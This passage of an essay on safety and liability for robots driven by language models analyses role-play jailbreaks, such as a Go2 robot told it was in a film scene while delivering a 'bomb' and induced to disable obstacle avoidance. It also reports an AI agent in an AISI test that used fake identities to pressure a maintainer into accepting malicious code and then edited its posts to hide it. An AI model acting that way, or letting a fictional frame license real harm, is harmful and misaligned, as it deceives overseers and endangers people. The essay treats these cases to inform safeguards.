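Each run would start a new conversation with no role, a butler role or the role of a robot that enjoys shoving its owner. Runs without a role would include neutral text of the same length. The researchers would take a reading right after the role or neutral text, before the planner wrote a command. Then they would have the planner read the same harmless command in every run, as Nadaf did with answers, to see whether the role changes the activations for the same words.

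The robot would then do ten ordinary chores, with a reading at each one, before receiving a plain request that it normally refuses, such as locking a visitor in the bathroom. A simple ratio tracks how much of the role's effect remains:

share of the shift left = (reading now − reading with no role) ÷ (reading just after the role − reading with no role)

If the reading is 10 with no role, 4 just after the villain role and 7 after the chores, half the shift remains. Comparing the last reading before the harmful request with what the robot does next gives four possible results.

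| Reading after the chores | Response to the later request | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near the default | Robot refuses | The role has worn off, at least for now |
| Still shifted | Robot complies | The role still affects requests outside the game |
| Near the default | Robot complies | The direction misses part of what the role does |
| Still shifted | Robot refuses | The role has changed the robot's manner more than its refusals |

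In some of the villain runs, the researchers should hold the reading at its no-role level when they make the harmful request. In others, they should push the activations by the same amount in a random direction. If the robot refuses more often only when they hold the reading at its no-role level, the shift was helping to cause the harm. If both changes increase refusals equally, almost any disturbance to the planner may be enough to stop it.

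Finally, the researchers would clear the context, repeat the request and check that the readings return to their starting level, as they should unless the robot's software has stored something from the game. The researchers should run the same procedure on a copy of the planner trained on harmful robot plans. That copy's readings should stay shifted after the context is cleared. If they don't, the method can't detect a lasting change.

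One conversation produces thousands of readings, but they are not independent, so each conversation should count as one data point. The team would need hundreds of conversations for each role to detect a modest effect on the robot's behavior. It could run most of them in simulation and repeat the clearest cases on the physical robot.

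## Can a robot's physical act be only pretence?

Even if measurements showed that a role had barely affected a planner, the robot would still have moved. In the trial where the Go2 said it was only in a film scene, Robey and colleagues had cast it as an actor delivering a prop. The task behind the fiction was to deliver a bomb. The robot walked forward and sat down on command, and it also told its listeners, "In real life, I'm a robot dog who loves to make people happy."

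The robot could distinguish the film from real life in what it said, but not in how it moved. If it had nothing dangerous on its back, it walked a short way and sat down, which harms nobody. If it had been carrying a real bomb, the same two commands would have delivered it, regardless of the story or what the robot said about it.

### Why a story protects a sentence

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin studies utterances that do something instead of describing it, such as betting, marrying or naming a ship. He argues that these succeed only under certain conditions. For example, there must be an accepted procedure, and the right people must carry it out correctly and completely. He says that such words are also "hollow or void" when an actor speaks them on stage, so exchanging vows in a play doesn't marry two actors.

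Austin adds that a void act can still have consequences. A married man who goes through a second wedding doesn't gain a second wife, but he commits bigamy. In another of Austin's examples, someone with no authority to name a ship smashes the bottle against it, announces a name and kicks away the chocks. The ship doesn't get the name, but it would still slide into the water.

Searle's *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975) explains how fiction removes the usual commitments of an assertion. A journalist who reports that a meeting took place is committed to the truth of the report, and should believe it and have evidence for it. A novelist can write the same sentence without these commitments. The words keep their ordinary meanings, but conventions shared by authors and readers suspend the normal rules of assertion. In Searle's terms, the novelist pretends to assert something without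 trying to deceive anyone, like a player in a game of charades.

A chatbot's story has this protection as long as its reader knows it is a story. A robot's control software has no way of treating a command as fiction, so it runs a command to walk forward whether the command came from a film scene or a delivery job.

Searle argues that a play's script consists mostly of serious directions to the actors, and he compares it to a recipe. The play he quotes opens with an electric light burning, so somebody has to turn on a real light. A planner's commands are more like these directions than like the dialogue, because they specify what the robot's body should really do, even when the reason for doing it is a story.

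### How much of an act can be pretended?

According to Searle, people pretend to do something complex by really doing simpler things that would normally be part of it. Someone pretends to hit a person by really moving an arm and fist, and this is pretence because the fist doesn't land. Children pretend to drive a parked car by really turning the wheel and pushing the gear lever, and this is pretence because the car is stationary. If somebody had left the engine running, the children's movements might really drive the car.

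A robot can therefore take part in a pretence. It could swing an arm and stop short of someone's face, or Max could have aimed at the wall. But what the robot does must differ from what it pretends to do, and some robots have no command that allows this. In *Pretending* (1958), Austin describes a golfer who wants to pretend to hole a putt in front of a crowd. There may be nothing he can do that looks enough like holing the putt without actually holing it. A planner limited to Move, Turn and Stop has a similar problem, because it has no mock version of Move. Makers could add commands for stage fighting, such as a swing that always stops 30 centimeters short, so that a planner playing a villain would have a harmless option that fits the role.

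Austin also notes that a pretended bite has to resemble a real one up to a point, and could turn into one "but for precautions". Human actors use blunt swords and rehearse their moves for this reason. A robot's obstacle avoidance could serve the same purpose in a pretended collision, but Robey and colleagues found that they could get the Go2's model to switch it off.

Austin's most useful example for the case of Max is a party guest who has to pretend to be a hyena. The guest goes down on all fours, attempts a hideous laugh and then bites a sizeable piece out of Austin's calf. Austin says that the guest can't excuse this as only pretending. But the guest hasn't turned out to be a hyena either, because the line he has crossed is between pretending to be a hyena and behaving like a thug.

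If Howell's video is genuine, Max really shot a man, even though it was playing a villain. That doesn't mean Max really is a villain because, as Austin concludes, someone who isn't only pretending to be a thing need not really be that thing. Whether Max is disposed to shoot people outside the game is a separate question.

The limits of a game depend on who is playing and what they expect. Austin remarks in a footnote that if Nero ordered you to play a hyena in the arena, it might be wise to take a real bite. Howell had asked to be shot, so a pellet in the chest was arguably within the limits of his game. A visitor who walked in would not have agreed to the game. In his lectures, Austin imagines somebody picking George for a team and George grunting that he isn't playing, which makes it debatable whether George has been picked. A ball thrown at George would have hit him whether he was playing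 or not.

### Who is pretending?

Austin thinks that pretending usually hides something. In one of his examples, a man pretends to be cleaning windows while he takes note of the valuables inside. He really is cleaning them, and doing it well, but he is using the cleaning as a cover for planning a burglary. An act can be part of a pretence and also be completely real. In the Go2 trial, the researchers, rather than the robot, used the film as a cover to conceal the purpose of the request, and the robot's movements were as real as the man's cleaning.

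The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to Austin in 1958 that not all pretending fits this pattern. *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending* (Bayne, 2003) describes her example of people playing tennis without a ball. She calls it a mock performance because they aren't trying to fool anybody. This fits the Go2's film scene better, since the robot openly said that it was in a film. But mock tennis is safe for nearby windows only because there is no ball. With a ball, the same strokes could break them. Likewise, the Go2's movements in the film scene could do real harm if the bomb were real.

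Searle adds that nobody can pretend without intending to. If a language model has no intentions, then it can't pretend, and a robot it controls simply moves. The villain character isn't pretending either. Macbeth means to kill Duncan, and only the actor playing Macbeth pretends to. So anyone who says that Max was "only pretending" assumes that someone other than the villain intended the pretence. There is such an actor on the view that the Assistant plays the other characters, but not on the view that it is role-play all the way down.

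### The actor with the prop gun

If there is such an actor, the robot's best defence is a comparison with a film actor who fires a gun at a colleague, reasonably believing it to be a prop, and injures her because it was loaded. He can't say that he only pretended to shoot, but he can say that he was mistaken about what he was doing. Austin observes that when people act by accident or mistake, we are often unwilling to say simply that they did it. Bayne mentions a related idea of Anscombe's, that an act can be intentional under one description but not another. A man may intend to saw a plank without intending to saw oak, even though the plank is oak. Similarly, the film actor intended to fire the prop in his hand but not to fire a loaded gun.

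For this defence to apply, the robot would have to treat the weapon as dangerous in the film but harmless on the set, a distinction the story blurs. It would also need good grounds for treating the weapon as harmless, and it should stop if those grounds disappeared. A user's statement that this is only a film is weak evidence, because someone who wanted to cause a real injury would say the same.

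An invented example shows how weak. A robot playing a villain has to bring a hammer down on a man's hand, and the hammer is either foam or steel. Each piece of evidence changes the odds as follows:

odds of steel after = odds of steel before × (chance of the evidence if steel ÷ chance of the evidence if foam)

Suppose the odds that the hammer is steel rather than foam start at 1 to 9. The user then says it is a prop, which users say 90% of the time when the hammer is foam and 30% of the time when it is steel. The odds of steel fall to 1 to 27, so a swing would still have a 3.6% chance of crushing the man's hand. Now suppose the robot weighs the hammer with its arm and finds it light, which happens 99% of the time with foam and 0.1% of the time with steel. The odds fall to 1 to 26,730. With these numbers, the weighing gives the robot a much stronger reason than the user's word to believe the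 hammer is foam.

Weighing the hammer helps only if the result reaches the planner. If the robot's software reports just "hammer grasped", the arm may have measured the weight of a steel hammer while the planner's context still describes a prop. The planner then chooses the blow without the evidence it needed, even though the robot as a whole had it.

### What the robot takes the scene to be

A robot can't treat everything in a scene as fictional and still act in it. Searle suggests identifying which parts of a story are fictional by asking what would count as a mistake. Conan Doyle made no mistake by inventing Dr. Watson, but he would have made one if he had sent Holmes and Watson from Baker Street to Paddington Station by an impossible route, because those places are real. In the hammer scene, a robot that misses the hand by ten centimeters has made a mistake, so the position of the hand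 is real for the robot, as London is in the Holmes stories. At most, the robot could treat certain facts as fictional, such as the hardness of the hammer or the man's ability to feel pain.

This leaves three cases. In one, the robot mistakes the scene for fiction in the respects that matter, so it represents the hammer as foam or the hand as a dummy's. This error is factual, so better evidence should stop the robot. Some planners were more cautious near an apparent person, which suggests that such facts can affect what a robot does. The actor's defence could work only in this case, and only if the robot had good grounds for its error.

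In another case, the robot represents the hammer as steel and the hand as a living man's, and strikes because the role calls for it. The robot treats the story as permission to strike, but has no false belief about the hammer or the hand. It is like the guest who knows whose calf he is biting, so the actor's defence fails.

Finally, the robot may represent neither. The planner receives a request and produces a fitting command without representing whether the hammer is a prop. The robot then has no mistaken belief that would excuse the blow, but it also doesn't know that the blow will hurt anyone. Some current models may have a similar gap, since none of the models that put a can of compressed air on a burner mentioned that it could explode.

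Researchers could try to tell these cases apart with a realistic dummy hand. They would give the robot a villain role and a steel hammer, and tell it that the hammer is foam. In one run, they would add the hammer's true weight to the planner's context. In another, they would place a glass where the blow would knock it over. If the robot moves the glass out of the way first, it has treated the blow as real. The table shows the behavior expected in each case.

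| What the robot represents | After it receives the true weight | With a glass beside the hand |
|---|---|---|
| A fictional scene | Stops | Leaves the glass and strikes |
| A real scene, but it acts anyway | Strikes | May move the glass, then strikes |
| Neither | Usually strikes | Leaves the glass and strikes |

A robot that always moves the glass may just be tidying up, so the researchers should repeat the scene with a hammer that the robot has weighed and found to be foam. They should also vary the wording of the weight report, since a word like "steel" might trigger a refusal even if the planner hasn't worked out what the hammer would do. A robot that stops only when the report uses certain words probably belongs in the last row.

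### Why the robot's own account is weak evidence

A robot's words may not match its actions, so asking it whether it thinks the scene is real would be much easier but possibly unreliable. Zhang and colleagues found that models acting as robot planners sometimes refused a harmful request in words while issuing the harmful command. They suggest that safety training focuses on ordinary language and has less effect on commands that resemble computer code.

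The same mismatch occurs in the other direction, as when the roles written for chatbots made a planner talk like a villain but hardly act like one. So neither a polite refusal nor a threat shows what a robot will do.

When a human actor says he is only acting, we learn something from it because we expect the same intention to guide his speech and his hands. A planner's speech and commands are part of the same text, but training may have shaped them differently. In the Go2's response, the line about real life also came after the commands, so it could not have influenced them.

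A robot's reassurance is evidence of safety only if the robot gives it more often when its actions are safe. If the Go2's model had no information about the load, it would have been just as likely to call the scene a movie if the robot had been carrying a real bomb. In that case, the remark shows how the model continued a story about a film, but it is not evidence about the danger.

Zhang and colleagues added a check to LLaVA-1.5 that scores how well the model's words and commands agree in meaning, and treats a mismatch as a warning sign. With requests designed to exploit such a mismatch, the rate of harmful commands fell from 0.36 to 0.21. With the villain role, it fell only from 0.40 to 0.34. One likely reason is that when a villain announces an attack and then orders it, the words and commands match. A guardrail for a robot playing a role needs to examine the command and the scene around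 it, and give little weight to what the robot says.

### What "only a changed output" can mean

If the role left the model's weights unchanged and the robot would still refuse harmful requests made without the role-play, it is fair to say that only the robot's output changed. For a chatbot, this would also suggest that the role had little physical effect, because describing a stabbing injures no one. But a robot's output includes its movements, so it can injure someone even if nothing else about the robot changed.

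Austin's contrast between imagining and pretending helps explain the difference between writing a villain's story and acting it out through a robot. He says that a prisoner can always imagine that the walls of his cell aren't there, but it may be no good pretending that they aren't, because they are solid enough to stop him from acting as if they were gone. A model that writes the story for a reader is like someone imagining. When the model controls a robot, acting out the story includes real movements around solid objects and people.

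The invented robot A's role affected only the shoving game. Learning that only its output had changed should reassure a visitor, who is no more likely than before to be locked in the bathroom. The owner has no reason to be reassured, because the robot will still knock him down nine times out of ten when the game requires it, even though its disposition hasn't changed.

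## What does a human reader stop that a robot does not?

Before a chatbot's harmful text can injure anyone, a person has to take it seriously, decide to act on it, keep to that decision despite having time to reconsider, be able to carry it out, and avoid being stopped by others. A robot that carries out its own plan only has to be able to do it and not be stopped. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a 2026 white paper from a new nonprofit called the Physical AI Safety Institute, uses the term "human bottleneck" for the need to persuade a person first.

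### From ten thousand texts to five injuries

The risk that a harmful text leads to an injury is a product of conditional probabilities. Each one applies only to the people who got through the steps before it:

P(injury) = P(takes it seriously) × P(chooses to act and doesn't back out) × P(is able to) × P(nobody stops it)

Suppose that these probabilities are 0.1, 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 for a reader. The numbers are invented, and only show how the steps combine:

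0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0005

A robot that runs its plan skips the first two steps. If it manages the movement 70% of the time and nobody stops it half the time, the risk is

0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

The table follows 10,000 harmful texts and 10,000 harmful robot plans through the same steps.

| Step | Readers left | Robots left |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes harmful text or a harmful plan | 10,000 | 10,000 |
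| Takes it seriously | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Chooses to act and doesn't back out | 50 | 10,000 |
| Is able to | 10 | 7,000 |
| Nobody stops it | 5 | 3,500 |

In this example, a robot's plan is 700 times as likely to injure someone as text given to a human reader. The robot's greater ability explains a factor of only 3.5. The remaining factor of 200 comes from leaving out the two steps at which a person decides whether to act.

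Both calculations start after the model has written something harmful, so they leave out how often it refuses. A villain role can increase the number of harmful texts and plans, and the buffer determines how many of them cause an injury.

The ability step depends heavily on the kind of harm. Almost any adult can shove somebody, so the reader's 0.2 for this step would rise to nearly 1, and the plan would be only 140 times as risky with a robot as with a reader. For complicated harms, today's robots may be less able than people. The Physical AI Safety Institute concedes that a current AI system could more easily get a person to do a physical task than do it with a robot. It reports that models controlling robots typically complete 80% to 90% of tasks in controlled tests. If a harmful plan needed ten such tasks in a row, each with an 85% chance of success, the robot would finish it only about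 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰).

Delay also stops some people, because they lose their nerve, calm down or talk to a friend before they act. Suppose somebody who has decided to hurt a neighbor has a 10% chance each day of dropping the idea. After a week, fewer than half of such people would still intend to do it (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A robot's control software runs a command as soon as it arrives. A planner with a feedback loop can still change course between commands, but it may reconsider only the next step and not the aim.

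### A laboratory and a code project

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually direct test of the ability step in biology. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus. Of these, 77 could use the internet and leading language models from mid-2025, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

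These participants were willing and paid, and they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials in stock. Even with most of the other obstacles removed, about 95% failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The comparison between the groups is less certain than the high failure rate. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Newer models may help more. The trial also tested exceptionally difficult laboratory work over eight weeks, whereas people already know how to shove someone. Most of the harm a home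 robot could do to its owner takes no special skill, so only people's unwillingness and the intervention of others stop them from doing the same.

In July 2026, the maintainer of a real open-source project refused malicious code that an AI agent was trying to get into the project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing agents, models that carry out a series of actions on their own, on a computer-security challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how one agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

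AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone, and it still can't tell how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. The maintainer didn't need to know this, because a person who reads a proposal can reject it for what it would do, whether the model that wrote it was lying, mistaken or playing a part.

This is one refusal under unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and it found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. It also warns that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. Neither this case nor the biology trial measures how many ordinary readers would choose to do harm after reading a harmful text, although the invented example depends heavily on that choice.

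### An AI can argue with its reader

A reader's judgment protects less if the system writing the text is good at changing people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. On political questions, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking with professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking with AI raised it by about 21 pence.

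People were also poor at noticing bad arguments. Whether they felt the other party had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. A reader who relies on spotting a false claim, such as a claim that a weapon is only a prop, may therefore be a weak safeguard.

However, agreeing with a policy or giving away a few pence is very different from hurting someone. The participants had volunteered for a study, and it didn't ask them to do anything wrong. Even a large effect on the first two steps would leave much of the buffer in place. If persuasion doubled the probabilities of those steps in the invented example, the reader's risk would rise to 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.002. The robot's risk would still be 175 times as high.

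AI's effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That helps if a plan takes months, but not if the person acts the same afternoon, for example by making a donation they can't get back once they stop caring about the charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. A robot that speaks might lose some of this advantage, because it would need about two minutes to say 294 words. However, the study tested only text.

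The Physical AI Safety Institute cites a case now in litigation in which the first steps of the buffer allegedly failed. Google's Gemini allegedly sent a man to a storage unit at an airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck and eliminate witnesses. He went, waited for the truck and went home when it didn't come. The institute argues that a robot would not have faced the human bottleneck. The allegation only partly supports that argument, because the truck's absence would have stopped a robot too. But it suggests that some readers will take a model's instructions seriously and start to act on them, leaving only the later steps of the buffer to protect anyone.

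### A user who already wants to hurt someone

Someone who jailbreaks a robot in order to injure a housemate has already taken the idea seriously and chosen to act. It may seem, then, that a reader's judgment offers no protection against the people who are most dangerous, and that replacing a chatbot with a robot costs little. For such a user, the first two probabilities are 1, and the invented risk with a chatbot is

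1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

The robot's risk is still 0.35, so it is now 3.5 times as high instead of 700 times. The objection is right about the size of the change, and for simple violence the change may be even larger, because a person in the same room who wants to shove somebody can just do it. With an ability of 1, that person's risk is 0.5, which makes the robot a less reliable way to cause the harm.

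When a malicious user has only a chatbot, three things can still protect the victim. The user may lack the skill, the strength or access to the victim. The user may also have time to reconsider, even just before striking, a moment that someone who sends a robot never faces. And if the plan needs other people, each of them can refuse or call the police. A robot can weaken all three protections, especially for a user who is far away or would otherwise need an accomplice.

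The loss is much greater when the user meant no harm. In the table, only 50 of the 10,000 readers want to carry out the text. Giving those 50 robots would raise their expected injuries to others from 5 to 17.5. Giving robots to the other 9,950, who would never have hurt anyone, would add about 3,480 injuries. More than 99% of the increase therefore comes from users who meant no harm.

Real malicious users would account for a larger share than that, because they would try repeatedly and aim for worse injuries. But the calculation shows that a playful user loses the protection of being the one who decides whether to act on the text. An owner who reads that a fictional villain has pushed him downstairs can enjoy the story because he won't throw himself down the stairs. A robot playing the villain could push him whatever he intends, unless he objects in time and the robot responds.

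A human reader can also reject an idea that goes beyond what they asked for. The owner of the invented robot B asked for a shoving game, and the robot later locked a visitor in the bathroom. If a chatbot had suggested locking the visitor in, the owner could have found the idea strange and ignored it. With the robot, the owner may learn of the idea only after the visitor is locked in.

### What a body adds

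The agents in AISI's test also acted without a reader. They created accounts, posted messages and sent files without a person approving each step. Software agents, like robots, can therefore bypass the first steps of the buffer.

Whether a robot's action is harmful depends partly on its surroundings. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics*, that robots need safeguards that take account of context. In Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), George Pappas, the paper's senior author, gives the example of hot water, which is fine to pour into a mug but not onto someone's hand. Barez, a co-author, points out that the tilt of the kettle, the flow of the water and the path of the arm can be the same in both cases.

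A person who reads "pour the water over his hand" can see the danger, but software that receives the angle of a kettle can't detect it unless it also has data on what is under the spout. This is why so many of the RoboRisk tasks were dangerous although their instructions were ordinary. A planner playing a villain can exploit this gap because it can scald someone with an ordinary pouring command.

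The effect of a software action also depends on context, since deleting a file may be tidy or disastrous depending on what the file is. But a computer can usually check exactly which file it is about to delete, or try the deletion on a copy. The 2026 essay *open questions in physical ai safety* argues that a robot can only estimate what is around it and what its action would do. Its cameras may miss a hand behind the kettle, and a simulation of the kitchen never exactly matches the real one.

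The other difference is that physical harm may be impossible to undo. After the July incident, AISI and the software platform GitHub removed what the agent had left behind, but nobody can undo a burn that way. Some digital harm is also permanent, such as strangers reading stolen medical records, and it can spread much further than harm from one robot. A robot, however, can cause irreversible injury within a second or two of an ordinary command, often before anyone notices that something is wrong.

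Software can also wait while a person decides whether to approve an action, but a robot can't wait when a load is falling or a toddler is approaching. *open questions in physical ai safety* adds that stopping may be dangerous too. A drone that stops its motors falls, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still a hazard. A robot therefore needs a way to stop that is safe for what it is doing, and it has to choose one before a person could advise it.

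Sensors also don't always reveal whether an act is harmful. The essay's example is a chest compression that breaks a rib. The same force can be an assault or an attempt to save a life, depending on why somebody applies it and what would have happened otherwise. A fictional frame interferes with this judgment by supplying a false purpose for a real movement.

The essay also warns that robots with the same weights can all fail in the same way at the same time. A role affects only the robot that receives it, but if the robots also share software and standing instructions, wording that works on one is likely to work on the rest.

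### What could replace the reader?

Several safeguards can each do part of what a human reader does, but no single one can do all of it. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, distinguish the safety of a movement, of the decision behind it and of the robot's behavior as people experience it. A limit on force can prevent a hard collision but can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous at that moment. A program that judges plans may detect this danger, but it can't guarantee that the arm will stop in time. The table compares some possible substitutes for the reader.

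| Substitute | What it can judge | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Force and speed limits | How hard and fast the robot is moving | Harm that needs little force, such as locking a door |
| Keep-out zones | Whether an arm is about to enter the space around a person | Harm from a distance, and cases where touching someone is the task |
| Emergency stop | Whether a person or sensor has signaled a problem | Movements that are over before the signal |
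| Independent guardrail | Whether a plan breaks a rule in the present scene | Hazards that its rules or training don't cover |
| Confirmation by a person | What the act is for and whether people agree to it | Events too fast for a reply |

A speed limit can protect people without any understanding of the situation. The energy of a moving arm is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a 4-kilogram moving part carries 2 joules at 1 meter per second but only 0.125 joules at a quarter of that speed. The limit softens the blow whether the robot was playing a villain, misjudged a distance or followed a malicious order.

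A jailbreak persona can't affect a safety check that takes no language as input. Suppose a robot arm has to stop whenever a person comes within 50 centimeters, and separate software enforces this using only a distance sensor. A user can tell the planner that the person is an actor, a dummy or a ghost, but if the sensor measures 40 centimeters, the arm still stops. Barez recommends this kind of protection, including zones that a robot's arms can't enter and a physical emergency brake, because it doesn't depend on the AI being right.

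The planner must not be able to switch off the check the way it could switch off the Go2's obstacle avoidance. Kim and colleagues argue that safety training may improve a model's usual behavior but does not stop a bad decision from reaching the motors.

A check that a story can't bypass can still fail to prevent the harm. Max's shot would have passed the three simplest checks in the table. Pulling a trigger takes little force, the hand hardly moves, and Howell could have been standing well outside any keep-out zone. An emergency stop would have helped only if somebody had pressed it before the gun fired. Preventing the shot required something that could recognize a gun pointed at a person and block the robot from firing it.

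An independent guardrail can check a robot's commands in place of a human reader. *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, a paper on a voice-controlled robotic arm, describes one called RoboGuard. A protected language model turns general safety rules into specific ones for the current scene, and a second stage enforces them. If a guardrail reads the scene and the proposed command but not the conversation, the user can't simply tell it that everything is a film. A written sign in the scene might still mislead it, and Kim and colleagues warn that clever inputs can deceive guardrails that use language models.

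*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes a trade-off between checks that cover many situations but enforce their rules weakly and checks that enforce a few rules strictly. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that all six guardrails tested in a simulated home reduced harm from jailbreaks, but the most protective one also blocked 91% of safe requests. An owner whose robot refused nine in ten ordinary chores would soon want to turn the guardrail off, and would then have no protection.

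Using several checks together is an obvious response. Penn Engineering reports that the researchers behind *Beyond alignment* recommend explicit rules in the robot's standing instructions, checks at several stages and training data about safety. The first of these is the most exposed to a role, because the rules and the role are both text in the planner's context. The number of checks also matters less than whether they fail in the same situations:

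P(both checks miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If each of two checks misses 20% of harmful commands and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4%. If both rely on the same camera and somebody's hand is hidden from it, the second check may miss everything the first one missed, so 20% of harmful commands still get past both. A distance sensor and a guardrail that reads the scene are therefore more useful together than two copies of the same guardrail.

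Makers can also have the robot ask a person for approval before it does anything hazardous. Of all the substitutes, this comes closest to restoring the human reader, and the person can supply facts about purpose and consent that no sensor detects. But people tire of approving things, and a planner that writes its own requests could word them to win approval. Fixed software could instead produce a short description of the movement, the object in the robot's hand and the person nearest to it. The planner then couldn't use the long, fast messages that seem to make AI persuasive. The robot should ask the person it is about to touch as well as its owner, because a visitor may know nothing about the game.

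## Who is responsible when a robot in a role injures someone?

Suppose a hotel has a robot that carries luggage, and a language model from another company plans its actions. A visitor talks the robot into playing a villain, and it drives its loaded trolley into a guest and breaks her wrist. The visitor, the hotel, the robot's maker and the model's developer could each bear some responsibility, and some people would add the robot itself.

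There is no known court decision on a case like this. Barez wrote in June 2026 that the laws that seem to apply, such as product liability and consumer protection laws, "have not been tested in these new situations". Any answer for the hotel therefore has to rely on general rules, which a court might apply differently.

### Is anybody to blame?

We usually blame people for an injury only if they had some control over what happened and could have known it might happen. If the visitor wanted the guest hurt, he clearly deserves blame. But suppose he expected the robot only to act menacing. The receptionist was on the phone, the hotel had bought a robot advertised as safe, and the maker had tested it with hundreds of harmful requests, all of which it refused. They can all say they didn't expect the injury, and it is hard to know what blaming the robot would achieve.

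In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias called this kind of problem a responsibility gap. He argued that when a machine learns from its own experience, its makers and operators can no longer predict or control what it does, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible. In 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it would be unfair to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, and punishing the machine would make no sense. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

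Matthias's argument doesn't fit the hotel robot very well. The robot's weights did not change in the lobby, so learning had not put it beyond the maker's control. The maker couldn't have predicted the visitor's exact words, but it could have predicted that somebody would eventually jailbreak the robot, because researchers had already jailbroken other robots in 2024. Similarly, someone who leaves a swimming pool unfenced can foresee that a child might fall in without knowing which child it will be.

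Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a machine when nobody could fairly be held responsible for its actions. If so, anyone who uses one anyway can be blamed for using it.

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that technology creates no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with it. Even if nobody foresaw the collision, the guest can ask the hotel for an explanation, ask the maker to justify its testing, and insist that both change what they do. Tigard's argument seems right, although it may not satisfy her if she wants to know who did this to her.

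People can also blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame despite having had little control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In the hotel, that human would be the receptionist. She had an emergency stop button on her desk, but the trolley reached the guest in two seconds. A manager could truthfully write that she "failed to intervene", but that would leave out how little chance she had to stop it.

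### A tool or a drugged porter

Who deserves the blame seems to depend partly on whether the role changed the robot's disposition. If the robot had always been disposed to ram people when given such a role, then the visitor used it as a tool, as he might have used the trolley. The act was his, and how much he is to blame depends on what he intended and expected.

If the role gave the robot a new disposition, the robot is more like a human porter who attacks a guest after someone secretly drugs or hypnotizes him. We excuse the porter and blame the person who did this to him, so the visitor is again to blame.

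Neither comparison excuses the robot's maker. Unlike the porter's parents, who didn't design him, the maker chose the model, decided how thoroughly to test it, and decided whether to put a guardrail between the planner and the wheels. If the robot was an instrument, the maker sold one that already had a dangerous tendency. If the role worked like a drug, the maker sold a machine that any stranger could drug by talking to it, and could hardly defend itself by pointing out that someone else had done the talking.

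The disposition question matters more for what happens later. Suppose the visitor goes home, and an hour later the robot locks another guest in the luggage room. A robot that had only followed the visitor's game would not have done this. The visitor started the trouble, but he may have had no reason to expect a second victim. The hotel deserves more of the blame for the second injury than for the first, because it knew the robot had already hurt somebody and left it running.

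### What the guest can claim in the EU

In the EU, the guest may be able to recover her medical bills and lost wages from the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. She must prove that she was injured, that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

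Software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A service that lets people control a product by voice counts as a component if it is within the product maker's control. The guest can therefore claim against the robot's maker and, if a defect in the model made the robot defective, against the model's developer. If both are liable and her losses come to €30,000, she can collect the full amount from either company, which can then try to recover a share from the other. If the maker is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer.

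The model's developer may have a defense, because a component manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the product's defect is due to the product's design or its maker's instructions. The developer could argue that its model was safe enough for conversation and became dangerous only when the robot's maker connected it to a heavy trolley without a guardrail. If volunteers had developed the model and released it free as open-source software, outside any commercial activity, the guest could claim against the robot's maker but not against the volunteers.

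The hotel is mostly outside these rules because it neither made nor sold the robot. That could change if a hotel chain altered its robots, creating a new hazard, and then supplied them to other hotels. Otherwise, the guest's claims against the hotel and the visitor depend on national law. According to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026), people had expected a separate AI Liability Directive to fill some of the gaps in such claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

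### Is a robot that plays a villain defective?

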